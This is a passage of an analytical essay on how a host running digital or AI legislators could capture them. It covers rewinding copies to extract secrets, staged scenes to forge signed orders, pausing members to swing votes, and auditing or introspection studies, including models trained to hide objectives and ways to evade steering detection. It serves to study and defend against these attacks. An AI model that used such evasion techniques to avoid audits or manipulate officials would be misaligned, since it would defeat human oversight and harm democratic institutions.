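Hanson's ems fear mind-theft partly because it exposes secrets. A copied official can reveal a secret without meaning to betray anyone. Suppose a finance minister will accept any budget of at least 62 billion and has told nobody. The host starts a copy, plays the other side in the negotiation and offers 50 billion, which the copy refuses. The host rewinds the copy and offers 75 billion, which it accepts. By rewinding again and halving the remaining range each time, the host can find any figure between 1 and 100 billion, to the nearest billion, in seven runs. A human negotiator would learn a good deal about the other side from such a series of offers, but the copy remembers nothing of the earlier runs. The real minister then enters the talks without knowing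 that the host has its figure.

A host could also learn a sealed vote by running a copy of the official up to the moment of voting and reading its ballot. Secret ballots discourage bribery because a briber can't check how the official voted. A briber working with the host could check, and pay only if the official voted as agreed.

The same technique has legitimate uses. Hanson expects courts to consult archived copies to clarify what someone knew and intended. He also describes a "safe", from which two short-lived copies can send out only one bit of information. An em can use it to show a second em that the second would agree if it knew what the first knows. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports whether a crime is being committed and then discards its memories of the search. The privacy of these arrangements depends on limiting what information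 gets out. But a host who questions a minister's copy keeps the whole conversation, even though the copy forgets it.

Copies also make officials easier to predict. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes that organisations seeking trustworthy workers put copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations to learn where its loyalties lie. In a legislature, the same method would give a party manager an unusually accurate vote count. The host could run copies of the members through tomorrow's debate with the bill worded in twenty ways, then tell a friendly party which wording would win a majority, or that it should wait. This is closer to espionage than to host capture, since the real members think and vote undisturbed, but a captor could use it to choose which member to target.

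The forecasts would be rough because small accidents can change the course of a debate. The host could only estimate how likely each outcome is, and if a member supports the bill in 60 of 100 runs, the true chance could easily be 50% or 70%. Shulman also mentions the fear that copies' values will change as their experiences diverge. In a fast assembly, members would live through years in a day, so a forecast from yesterday's snapshot would miss any change in their views since then.

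### Copies that sign

A copy can speak or sign for the original far more convincingly than an impostor could, because it talks like the official and remembers everything up to the snapshot. If the signing key is part of the official's state, the copy has it too, so the host doesn't need to extract it. The host can show the copy false reports of a flood and ask it to sign an emergency order. The copy signs in good faith, and the host can then issue the order, with a cryptographically valid signature, in a country where there has been no flood.

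An identity check alone would not catch this forgery, because the copy would match the official. The host's problem is that the original will deny having signed. The law would have to decide whose word counts, perhaps by recognising only one registered instance as the holder of the office. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may share responsibilities, much as people today answer for what they did years earlier. A minister could reasonably object to that rule if a stolen copy had signed the order.

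### Practising on a copy

Persuasion usually gets harder after a failed attempt because the official becomes warier. A host can rewind the official to erase its memory of the attempt, then try again using what the host learned from the failure. Christiano thinks that enough persuasion could probably get a digital person to hand over its own source code, and that this is especially plausible if an attacker can rewind and replay it. A host could use the same method to get a signing key or a promise.

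The best real evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned from the games. Its training used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting far stronger than any human player. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost. The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

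A Go program is much simpler than a legislator, and debate over a bill has no agreed winner, as a game of Go does. But the experiment shows that an attacker doesn't have to be cleverer than its target if it can practise on a copy for long enough.

### Forty copies of one mind

Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies of a mind could find its psychological weaknesses and refine attacks that then work on its entire "copy clan". Copies of one mind might hold forty of the assembly's 101 seats because voters in forty districts like the same candidate, or because one company sells the best model. A script that works on one of the forty would probably work on all of them, and the host would then need only 11 of the other 61 members for a majority of 51.

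Having different members makes the search longer, though not by much. Forty different minds need forty separate searches, which with 100 copies take two hours instead of three minutes. The greater benefit comes from minds that have no usable weakness. Say that each distinct mind has a 5% chance of having one on a particular bill, and that these chances are independent. The captor's chance of reversing the result is then roughly as follows:

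| Result without the captor | Members the captor must switch | 40 of the opponents are copies of one mind | All opponents are different minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill loses 31–70 | 20 | 5% | Less than one in a billion |
| Bill loses 50–51 | 1 | 46% | 93% |

If forty members of an assembly are copies of one mind, a captor that finds a weakness in that mind can change forty votes and reverse a landslide. On a close vote, copies help the defenders. The captor then needs to turn only one opponent, and 51 different opponents give it 51 chances to find a weak one, compared with 12 if forty of them are identical. An assembly of different minds would be safest if important decisions also needed more than a bare majority.

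The assumption that weaknesses are independent favours the defenders. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's method from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in over 90% of games. Human players have also used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The programs shared a weakness, even though the adversary rarely managed to exploit it in programs it hadn't trained against. A chamber of 101 AI models from different companies, trained by similar methods on much the same text, might also share weaknesses.

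Copies also become less alike over time, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. The attack on KataGo's latest version also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. Shulman expects some lessons from experiments on copies to depend on quirks of the mind studied and others to carry over to unrelated emulations. Forty emulations of one politician that have spent subjective decades on different committees may no longer be swayed by the same speech. If AI members share weights, they would probably all keep any weakness in those weights.

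Warning the forty members about the trick may not be enough. KataGo's developers began including positions from the attack in its training, and the original adversary's win rate fell to between 0 and 6% against a version from May 2023, depending on the settings. The adversary was then trained further and won 47% of its games against that version on a stronger setting. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that had received more than twice as much of this protective training.

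### What limits the attack

The copy has to believe that the staged scene is real. Hanson thinks intelligent artificial characters would usually be too expensive for virtual worlds, which would make a crowded meeting hard to fake. Faking a ten-minute talk with one stranger would cost much less, particularly if an ordinary AI system can play the stranger. To fake a cabinet meeting convincingly, the host would also have to be able to copy the dozen colleagues whom the minister knows well.

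Hanson also expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. Ems in unusual situations would then suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. Officials with this habit would resist strange offers, so a captor would do better to simulate dull scenes that differ only slightly from a normal working day. But such officials might also treat a real emergency as another test.

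An official could also refuse to commit itself on any request that it can't verify with someone outside the host. If this cut p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, 100 copies would need two days instead of three minutes, which is too slow for many votes. The official would have to follow this policy in every situation the host can invent, even when an exception seems obviously right. Exceptions would be tempting at 1,000 times human speed, because the official would wait 17 subjective hours for a person outside to reply in one minute.

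The host can't rewind the outside world. If it rewinds the real official after a conversation with an auditor, the auditor still remembers what the official said. The host can avoid this by working on isolated copies, but then the real auditor can't take part and the host has to fake one. If some members of an assembly ran on another host, they would remember a debate that the rewound members had forgotten. A trusted chip that counts an official's steps could also block the host from running the same step twice. Without some such outside check, a host could exploit the speed of a fast assembly. The members would deal mostly with one another, so a single host that ran all 101 of them could rewind the whole chamber before anyone outside had read the agenda.

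## How could pausing or slowing some members change a vote?

Pausing a member is the simplest thing a host can do to it. The host stops giving the member processor time until the vote is over. It doesn't have to understand the member's mind, forge a briefing or search through thousands of staged meetings. The pause doesn't change the member's state, so nobody who inspects its memory or weights will find an alteration. The gap also looks like an ordinary data centre fault, such as a failed power supply or an update that overran.

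Encrypting a member's mind doesn't stop the host from pausing it. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano accepts that a malicious operator could still kill the person inside the encrypted home he proposes. He also suggests that the home could pause itself whenever it asks for computing power and doesn't get it. A host could then pause a member by claiming a shortage.

### Counting the votes

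Many legislatures decide by a majority of the members present and voting. In the 101-member fast assembly, a bill that 53 members oppose and 48 support would fail if everyone voted. If the host pauses six of the opponents, it passes by 48 votes to 47. In general, when N members oppose a bill and Y support it, the host must pause N − Y + 1 opponents for it to pass. To block a bill that has 53 supporters and 48 opponents, the host has to pause five supporters, because a tied motion normally fails.

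The assembly could instead require a majority of all seats, which is 51 votes however many members are running. Pausing opponents then achieves nothing, because a bill with 48 supporters still has only 48 votes. But an absence has the same effect as a vote against, so a bill with 53 supporters fails if the host pauses three of them and leaves it with 50 votes.

Most assemblies also have a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present to do business. In an assembly of 101 with a quorum of 51, pausing 51 members would stop the assembly from sitting. That many simultaneous faults would look suspicious, unless the members all ran in one building that had just lost power. On a day when only 60 members attended, pausing ten would be enough. Where bills pass by a majority of those present, a quorum also limits what the host can achieve, but only loosely. The host could pause 50 opponents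 and still have a lawful sitting, in which a bill with 26 supporters would pass by 26 to 25.

### Stopping the house when a member is down

A stricter rule would halt all business whenever any member is down. This would prevent bills from passing just because their opponents were missing. But by pausing one member, the host could stop the assembly for as long as it liked, which amounts to a veto over everything the assembly does. Ordinary faults would also halt business often. If each member is down 1% of the time, and the faults are independent, all 101 members are running at once only about 36% of the time.

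Stopping a legislature also helps whoever governs without it. In *R (on the application of Miller) (Appellant) v The Prime Minister (Respondent)*, the UK Supreme Court's judgment on the 2019 suspension of Parliament, Hale and Reed (2019) explain that the government stays in office while Parliament is suspended. Ministers can still make delegated legislation, which is rules issued under powers in existing Acts, but members can't question them or take evidence in committees. A captor allied with the ministers of a fast assembly might therefore be content to stop the assembly altogether.

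A milder rule would let a result stand only if the missing members couldn't have reversed it. The 48–47 vote with six members missing would stay undecided until they came back. Under this rule the host can delay a close vote but can't win it. Delay is sometimes enough for a captor, for instance if a budget must pass by midnight.

| Rule | Pauses needed to pass a bill opposed 53–48 | Pauses needed to stop a bill backed 53–48 |
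|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present | 6 | 5 |
| Majority of all seats | Impossible | 3 |
| Result stands only if missing members couldn't reverse it | Impossible | 3, for as long as the pauses last |
| House halts if any member is down | Impossible | 1 |

The rules that stop a host from passing bills also make it easier for the host to block them. An assembly that fears bad laws more than the failure to pass good ones might accept this. The rules would serve it poorly, though, if the host already had a profitable contract with the state and only needed to prevent anyone from cancelling it.

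### Slow members and short gaps

Attendance rules don't protect against slowing, because a slowed member is still present and still votes. A member running at half the others' speed has half as much subjective time to read a bill, negotiate over it and draft amendments. If the assembly allows one clock hour between publishing a bill and voting on it, most members have 42 subjective days to study it and the slowed member has 21.

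Slowing one member can change the result of a vote by giving that member less time to persuade others. Suppose 53 members support a bill, 48 oppose it, and the opponents' leader has one clock minute to change three supporters' minds. At full speed that minute is about 17 subjective hours, enough for 33 half-hour conversations. If one conversation in ten changes a vote, the leader can expect to win about three members and defeat the bill by 51 votes to 50. At half speed the leader has time for only 16 conversations and can expect to win one or two members, so the bill passes. Colleagues would also find the leader tedious to talk to, since half an hour of conversation for the leader takes an hour of their time. The host could get a similar result by running the bill's supporters at double speed. Biological humans in the same assembly would be at a far worse disadvantage, with a thousandth of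 their colleagues' thinking time.

A pause before the vote could also change the result. In one clock minute, the other members could open a debate, amend the bill and close the debate. A member paused for that minute would return in time to vote on a bill it had never discussed, and the record would still show full attendance. The host could instead pause a member at the deadline for amendments or during the private meeting where a party decides its position.

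Normal reliability standards do little to prevent a host from pausing members selectively. A hosting contract that promises 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year for each member. A host that chose when the downtime occurred could keep a member out of 53 one-minute debates without breaching the contract.

### Keeping members out in 1642 and 1648

For centuries, rulers have removed legislators to change what a legislature does. On 4 January 1642 Charles I entered the House of Commons with an armed guard to arrest five members who opposed his policies, and asked the Speaker, William Lenthall, where they were. *Taking control* (Larminie, 2019) describes Lenthall kneeling and asking the king's pardon, saying he could neither see nor speak except as the House commanded. The five had already gone, and Charles left without them. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons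 Journal*, the clerk wrote down the king's opening words until Charles ordered him to stop.

Charles failed partly because arresting a human politician is public and awkward. He had to come in person, news of his approach arrived before he did, the members could run away, and he needed someone to tell him where they were. The host of a digital member already knows which machine the member runs on, and the member cannot leave.

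The army succeeded six years later. On 5 December 1648, towards the end of the civil wars, the Commons voted to keep seeking a settlement with the king, which the army's leaders opposed. The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood with soldiers on the stairs to the chamber to stop members on a list drawn up overnight. Lord Grey of Groby, who knew the members' faces better, helped identify them, according to History of Parliament's *6 December, 1648* (2012). UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide* counts 45 members arrested and 186 excluded, with another 86 leaving in protest. *The History of Parliament* (2023) gives a lower total of 209 imprisoned or kept out. Barely 200 members remained. A month later they set up a court to try the king, and he was beheaded on 30 January 1649.

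In November the army had demanded an end to the whole Parliament, but it instead kept the part it could use. Edmund Ludlow, an officer who supported the purge, wrote in his memoirs many years later that he saw no other way to bring the king to justice "in so regular a way" (quoted in Larminie 2018, *No deal*). A host that pauses a few members instead of shutting the assembly down gains the same advantage, because the chamber keeps its name, its procedures and its authority to make law.

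In principle, a rule requiring a majority of all members would have stopped the remaining members from passing anything. By UK Parliament's figures, 317 members had gone and only about 200 were left. But those 200 ignored the House of Lords when it voted against the trial, and with the army outside they might have ignored a voting rule too. A digital assembly could write the rule into the software that counts its votes, which would make it harder to ignore unless the captor also ran that software.

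The excluded members could at least complain, and two of the most stubborn prisoners, William Prynne and Clement Walker, published furious attacks on the army. A paused member can't protest until the host restarts it, and by then the vote is over.

Several constitutions protect legislators from arrest, mainly for the legislature's sake, so that nobody can empty a seat by locking up its occupant just before a vote. The US Constitution protects members of Congress while they attend a session and while they travel to and from it, except in cases of treason, felony and breach of the peace. A digital counterpart would forbid anyone to pause or slow a member during a session without the assembly's consent. To match the clause about travel, it should also apply while a member prepares and protect the network connection through which it takes part.

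Exceptions can weaken such a rule. The American wording would not have protected the five members, because Charles had charged them with high treason. A ban on pausing members "except for urgent maintenance" would have the same weakness, because the host would usually decide what was urgent.

### A court order that arrives 38 years late

The British case of 2019 is the closest modern parallel to a host pausing a whole chamber. On the advice of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, the Queen prorogued Parliament, ending its session and preventing it from meeting until the next one began. The next session was due to begin on 14 October, less than three weeks before the United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union. Hale and Reed distinguish prorogation, which is imposed on both Houses from outside, from a recess, which each House votes for itself and during which committees can go on working.

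The court held that a prorogation is unlawful if it frustrates Parliament's work as a legislature, or its supervision of the government, without reasonable justification. Johnson's prorogation had taken away five of the eight weeks between the summer recess and the planned departure. The government said it needed time to prepare a new legislative programme, but a former prime minister, John Major, gave evidence that this typically takes four to six days. The court found no reason for closing Parliament for so long and declared the prorogation void, without asking what Johnson's motive was.

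A test like Hale and Reed's would suit pausing well, because it would be hard to prove that a host meant to swing a vote when any pause can pass for a fault. The court would ask only whether the pause kept the member from doing its job and whether the host had a good enough explanation. If a member's server failed during the debate on the host's own contract and took a minute to restart, when servers of that type normally take two seconds, the host would have to explain both the timing and the delay.

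A remedy also has to come in time. Full Fact's *What does proroguing parliament mean?* reports that Parliament closed in the early hours of 10 September. The Supreme Court ruled two weeks later, on 24 September, which is very quick for a constitutional case. Eleven judges heard it straight after lower courts in England and Scotland had reached opposite conclusions. The Scottish challengers had already started their case on 30 July, before the Queen had made any order, and the government had answered that it was hypothetical and premature.

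In a fast assembly, 14 days is about 38 subjective years, and the three days of hearings alone would last about eight. In 2019 Parliament passed no laws while it was closed, so there was little to undo, and the same session resumed on 25 September, according to UK Parliament's *Prorogation ceremony 9 September 2019* (2019). If a host paused six members of a fast assembly, the other 95 might pass thousands of laws, rewrite the rules of procedure and fill every committee several times over before the court ordered the host to restart the six. Hale and Reed were considering a delay of weeks when they warned that, if a prorogation takes immediate effect, Parliament's eventual response may come too late.

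The disputed laws would be easier to cancel because people outside the assembly would have lived under them for only two weeks. The government might not have built or paid for much in that time. The damage inside the assembly would be harder to repair, because the returning members' opinions and alliances would be 38 years out of date and their colleagues would have long since learned to manage without them.

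In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on adapting democracy to AI, Jordan Fisher (2025) proposes that Congress should be able to quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing if it discovers unconstitutional behaviour. He argues that a month's delay might amount to years of subversion at the speed AI works. At the assembly's speed ratio, a month is about 83 subjective years. But a captor would want to control any switch that could quickly pause another branch's computers. It would be safer to restart a paused member automatically within seconds unless the host can show an independent body why the member should stay paused. A digital court running as fast as the assembly could hear the arguments, though it would need its own host.

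### Proxies and equal running time

An assembly could also let a proxy vote for a paused member, which would preserve the vote count. If six opponents were paused and their proxies voted as those members would have, the bill would still fail by 53 to 48. Proxies would do less to protect the debate, because a proxy who follows instructions written before the pause can't respond to an amendment moved during it. A human proxy outside the host's control couldn't keep up with the debate.

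Proxies can also make capture easier. If all the opponents have named the same colleague as their proxy, and the captor controls that colleague, every pause moves a vote from one side to the other. Three pauses are then enough to pass the bill by 51 votes to 50, whereas six would be needed if the paused members' votes went uncast. Members would be safer naming different proxies, preferably ones running on different hosts. Pairing is another possible defence. In this informal practice, used in some legislatures, a member on one side agrees not to vote because a member on the other is absent. If six supporters stood aside for the six paused opponents, the bill would fail by 47 to 42, with the margin unchanged. This requires the assembly to know how the paused members would have voted.

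Equal running time is the only one of these rules aimed directly at slowing. Every member would be entitled to the same subjective time between a bill's publication and the vote. Debates could run in rounds, and each new round would start only after every member had received its full share of time. A member that lost a minute would get its 17 subjective hours back before the vote, while everyone else waited a minute. The host would then gain nothing from brief pauses. A long pause would still delay the assembly, so members might agree to wait at most ten minutes and then use the paused member's proxy, or a replica running on another host.

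Fisher makes similar proposals for different purposes. He wants the law to give Congress as much total computing power as the executive, and he suggests guaranteeing every citizen a share of computing that nobody could sell or give away. His legislators are humans with AI assistants, so neither proposal is meant to stop a host from slowing a member. But the first would cover a case that equality among members misses. If a host slowed all 101 members by the same amount while ministers ran at full speed, the members would still be equal, but the assembly could no longer supervise the government.

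Somebody also has to measure each member's thinking time. Equal processor time doesn't guarantee equal thinking time when members are built differently. A host that controls a member's clock can falsify the record of how long the member ran, so the measurement would have to come from equipment the host doesn't control.

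## Would the official or anyone else notice?

The official is often the least able to notice. It experiences no gap when it is paused, and if the host changes the official's values, the official judges the change with the new ones. Colleagues would quickly miss a member who stopped replying, but they would struggle to tell an altered vote from an honest change of mind. Outside auditors can prove that an official's weights have changed if they have a record of the originals. An earlier saved version of the official could say whether it would have accepted a change, but it might also reject things the official had good reason to learn.

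### Checking for missing time

Bostrom and Shulman compare waking up as an emulation to recovering consciousness after a coma, and the comparison also fits an official that resumes after a pause. A coma patient can look at a calendar or ask a nurse how long they were unconscious, but the official has only the clock and the messages that the host passes on.

The official could check the time with a timekeeper outside the host's control. It would send the timekeeper a new random number, and the timekeeper would return the number and the current time, both digitally signed. The host can't forge the signature or reuse an old reply, which would contain the wrong number. If the times in two replies are a minute further apart than the official expected, it has been paused or slowed. An official that experiences 17 hours per minute wouldn't need a precise sense of time to notice the difference.

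The host can hold back the replies, although a long silence is a warning. A host that can edit the official's memory could delete the earlier reply or replace the key the official uses to check signatures. An AI official that runs only when called might see hundreds of gaps a day on an accurate clock, and would have to work out which of them mattered.

### Noticing an injected thought

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known test of whether a language model can tell that someone is interfering with its activations. It announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the full account. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words, much as researchers make persona vectors. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its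 network, and asked on each trial whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added one of the vectors to the model's activations while it answered. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model mostly missed weak injections, and very strong ones made it incoherent. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the injection plainly affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm.

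An official that had no reason to expect interference would probably do worse. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model typically called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having said it. A host that had forged an official's vote might use the same method to convince the official that it had meant to vote that way.

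Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two open models, injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with odd suggestions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

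Models may detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, early features respond to an injection by suppressing later features that otherwise make the model say it detects nothing. Removing the model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation and removed it before asking a 32-billion-weight Qwen model about it. The model's probability of answering yes rose from 0.3% to 39.9% if it had first read a document on how it might gain access to its earlier internal states. The same document made a larger Llama model less accurate. The Qwen model did about as well when the question wrongly described the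 change as a retraining of its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these results show models monitoring their own activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. The models couldn't reliably tell these prompts from real injections even when the researchers offered manipulated text as a possible answer. The researchers conclude that the models may only be sensing that something is unusual. An official could still use that sense as a crude alarm, but it would miss any changes by the host that didn't seem unusual.

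Training can make a model far better at detecting interference. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injections, and the best of them detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. Detection fell to almost nothing for vectors that pointed in a very different direction from those used in training, so a captor who knew about the training could evade detection. The trained models were also easier to steer. In the best detector, steering produced the chosen wrong answer on 34.8% of factual questions, up from 21.2% before the training. An official trained this way might correctly report interference with its thoughts and still vote as the captor wanted.

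### Noticing a false memory or a new value

Models are also poor at noticing edits to their own written reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning samples they gave to four open models and asked them which ones had changed. The models generally did only slightly better than guessing when they had been warned about possible changes, and no better than guessing without a warning. On two of the three sets of questions, they mostly failed to notice when the second half of the reasoning was missing.

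An irrelevant step was easier to spot. Models that were told one had been inserted found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. But detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic and didn't follow from the step before. A false inspection figure in an official's notes would be on topic. The strongest commercial models might do better, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because outsiders can't edit their reasoning.

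An official could notice a change to its weights only through the change's effects, and the evidence on whether models know their own dispositions is mixed. Lindsey cites work in which models fine-tuned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. By contrast, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for stating the rule when asked from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A captor might also be able to edit what an official reports about itself, since *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes producing such self-descriptions with very small changes to a model.

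Even accurate self-knowledge may not help, because an official with new values may see nothing in them to report.

### What colleagues would see

Colleagues would quickly notice if a member were paused, because the member would stop answering, but a changed vote is much harder to interpret. Suppose each of the 101 members has a 3% chance of honestly switching sides during the passage of a bill, and a captor switches one member on one bill in a hundred. Over a hundred bills, colleagues would see about 303 honest switches and one captured one. Anyone who accused every switcher of being captured would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

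They could do better by looking at how the switch came about. A member that changes its mind honestly has usually asked questions, wavered in committee and tried out the new arguments on friends. A switch with no such history is suspicious, although a host can produce a convincing history by rewinding the member and staging meetings until one persuades it. Domingues and colleagues found that retraining often disturbs unrelated behaviour, so people who deal with the member on other subjects might notice that it had become more servile or more callous.

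Asking the member for its reasons would help less. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people invented explanations for their own behaviour, much as Lindsey's model did for "bread". A captured member could give fluent and sincere reasons, and one that hasn't been captured might explain itself badly.

A colleague built on the same model would have no special insight either. Napa and colleagues found that models detect changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. But a colleague has separate memories, so a committee member that attended the same briefing and runs on another host can say that the note is wrong. A committee that hears evidence together would therefore be harder to deceive than a chair who hears it alone.

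### What auditors can measure

A hash is a short number that a standard procedure computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern procedure nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor who recorded the hash of an AI official's weights on the day it took office could recompute it later to see whether the weights had changed. The auditor would have to read the whole file, which is about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The auditor would also need to know that the host was running this file, because a dishonest host could keep the approved weights on a disk for inspection and run different ones. Chips that report which software they are running are meant to solve this problem.

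A matching hash of the weights doesn't rule out steering, new instructions or false notes. Hashes are also much less useful if the weights change legitimately. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that diagnoses its own mistakes and edits its weights to correct them, without training. Each edit it submits replaces the version in use. An official that learned like this would have a new hash after every edit, and an emulation's hash would change continually.

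An auditor could log a hash of each approved version of the weights and look for versions that weren't in the log, but a hash would show only that the weights had changed. *Imprint Reader* (2026) explores a way to describe in ordinary language which facts and behaviours a weight update has altered. To use this method, the auditor would need copies of the weights from before and after the update.

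An auditor with only a customer's access to a service can still test whether it behaves like the model it claims to run. The auditor puts the same questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

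Testing with random questions works best for detecting broad changes, such as a cheaper model running under the original's name. But a captor might alter very few answers. If the change affects one question in 10,000, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. The host might also recognise the auditor's questions and send them to the unaltered model.

Auditors can also search for a hidden objective without a trusted original to compare against. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what it was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

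Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran audits of this kind on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied passages of plain text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than this tool, although they require much deeper access.

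The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. With the best tool, it found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and very little when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A captor would presumably choose the combination that is hardest to detect. The investigator also knew that there was something to find, which an auditor of a real official wouldn't. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger model might do better.

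### Asking an earlier self

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state should approve or veto later modifications. This is attractive because the earlier self knows what the official used to value, and a later edit can't have affected its judgement. The check would also be quick, since at 1,000 times human speed the earlier self could spend a subjective week studying the official's recent work in about ten minutes.

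Comparison with an earlier saved state would have more trouble with legitimate learning. Suppose a member campaigned to save a small hospital, but after two subjective years on the health committee votes to close it, because the evidence shows that patients survive more often at a larger one. The member's saved state from election day would probably object. If it read the same evidence and changed its mind, the member's change would look like learning. If it still objected, that wouldn't prove tampering, because two years of visits and arguments may have taught the member things that a file of documents can't convey. Giving the earlier self all of those experiences wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would then agree simply from having become nearly the same mind as the later one.

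A veto therefore makes the most sense for changes that somebody else makes to the official, such as new weights from its supplier, and the least sense for the official's own changes of opinion. A model that edits its own weights falls somewhere in between.

Which earlier version of the official reviews a change also matters. If the most recent version reviews each change, a host could shift the official's values in twenty small steps, each acceptable to the version before, even though the version that voters elected would have refused the total change. If the election-day version reviews everything, it soon becomes a poor judge, because after one month of clock time it is 83 subjective years out of date.

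A host could abuse the review as well. If the earlier self runs on the host's computers, the host can keep rerunning it until it approves a bad change. A veto that automatically restored the earlier state would also give the host a lawful way to rewind an official that had learned something inconvenient. It would be safer to run the review once, on another host's machines, and let an objection start an inquiry while the official stays as it is.

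### Three attacks on the procurement chair

The example of the chair of the fast assembly's procurement committee shows what each of the four observers would notice. Suppose the host works for the water company. It could retrain the chair's weights to favour the company, change the note about the failed inspections, or pause the chair for the one clock minute in which the committee debates the contract.

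| Observer | Weight edit | False memory | One-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair | Probably notices nothing, and may approve of its new values | Notices only if it checks the note with the person who briefed it | Notices if it has a trusted clock or reads an honest record of the debate |
| Colleagues | May notice if its behaviour also changes on other subjects | Notice only if they know the true figure | Notice at once, but can't tell a pause from a fault |
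| Outside auditors | Detect it by hash if they can read the weights in use; otherwise they have to question the chair and may miss it | Find matching weights, and need an independent copy of the note | Can confirm the missing minute from outside records |
| An earlier self | Would probably object, if the snapshot predates the edit | Can correct the figure only if the snapshot dates from between the briefing and the change | Finds nothing to object to, because the pause left the chair's state unchanged |

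The hash check on the weight edit has to read 140 gigabytes, which at one gigabyte a second takes more than two minutes, or about 39 subjective hours for the committee. The vote could easily be over by then. An auditor would have to check the weights before each important decision, and again afterwards in case the host had swapped them in the meantime.

Whether a snapshot of the chair would reveal the false memory depends on when the host last saved one. A snapshot from Sunday would contain nothing about the inspections. One from just after Monday's briefing would still contain the note with three failures, and comparing it with the chair's present memory would expose the change in seconds. However, the host probably keeps the snapshots and could delete that one or edit it in the same way.

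The pause is the easiest of the three to notice and may be the hardest to punish. The committee would know the chair was missing before the chair did. But the chair's weights, notes and values would be intact, and the main evidence against the host would be that the server failed during the critical minute.

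## Has control of an institution's computers been used against it?

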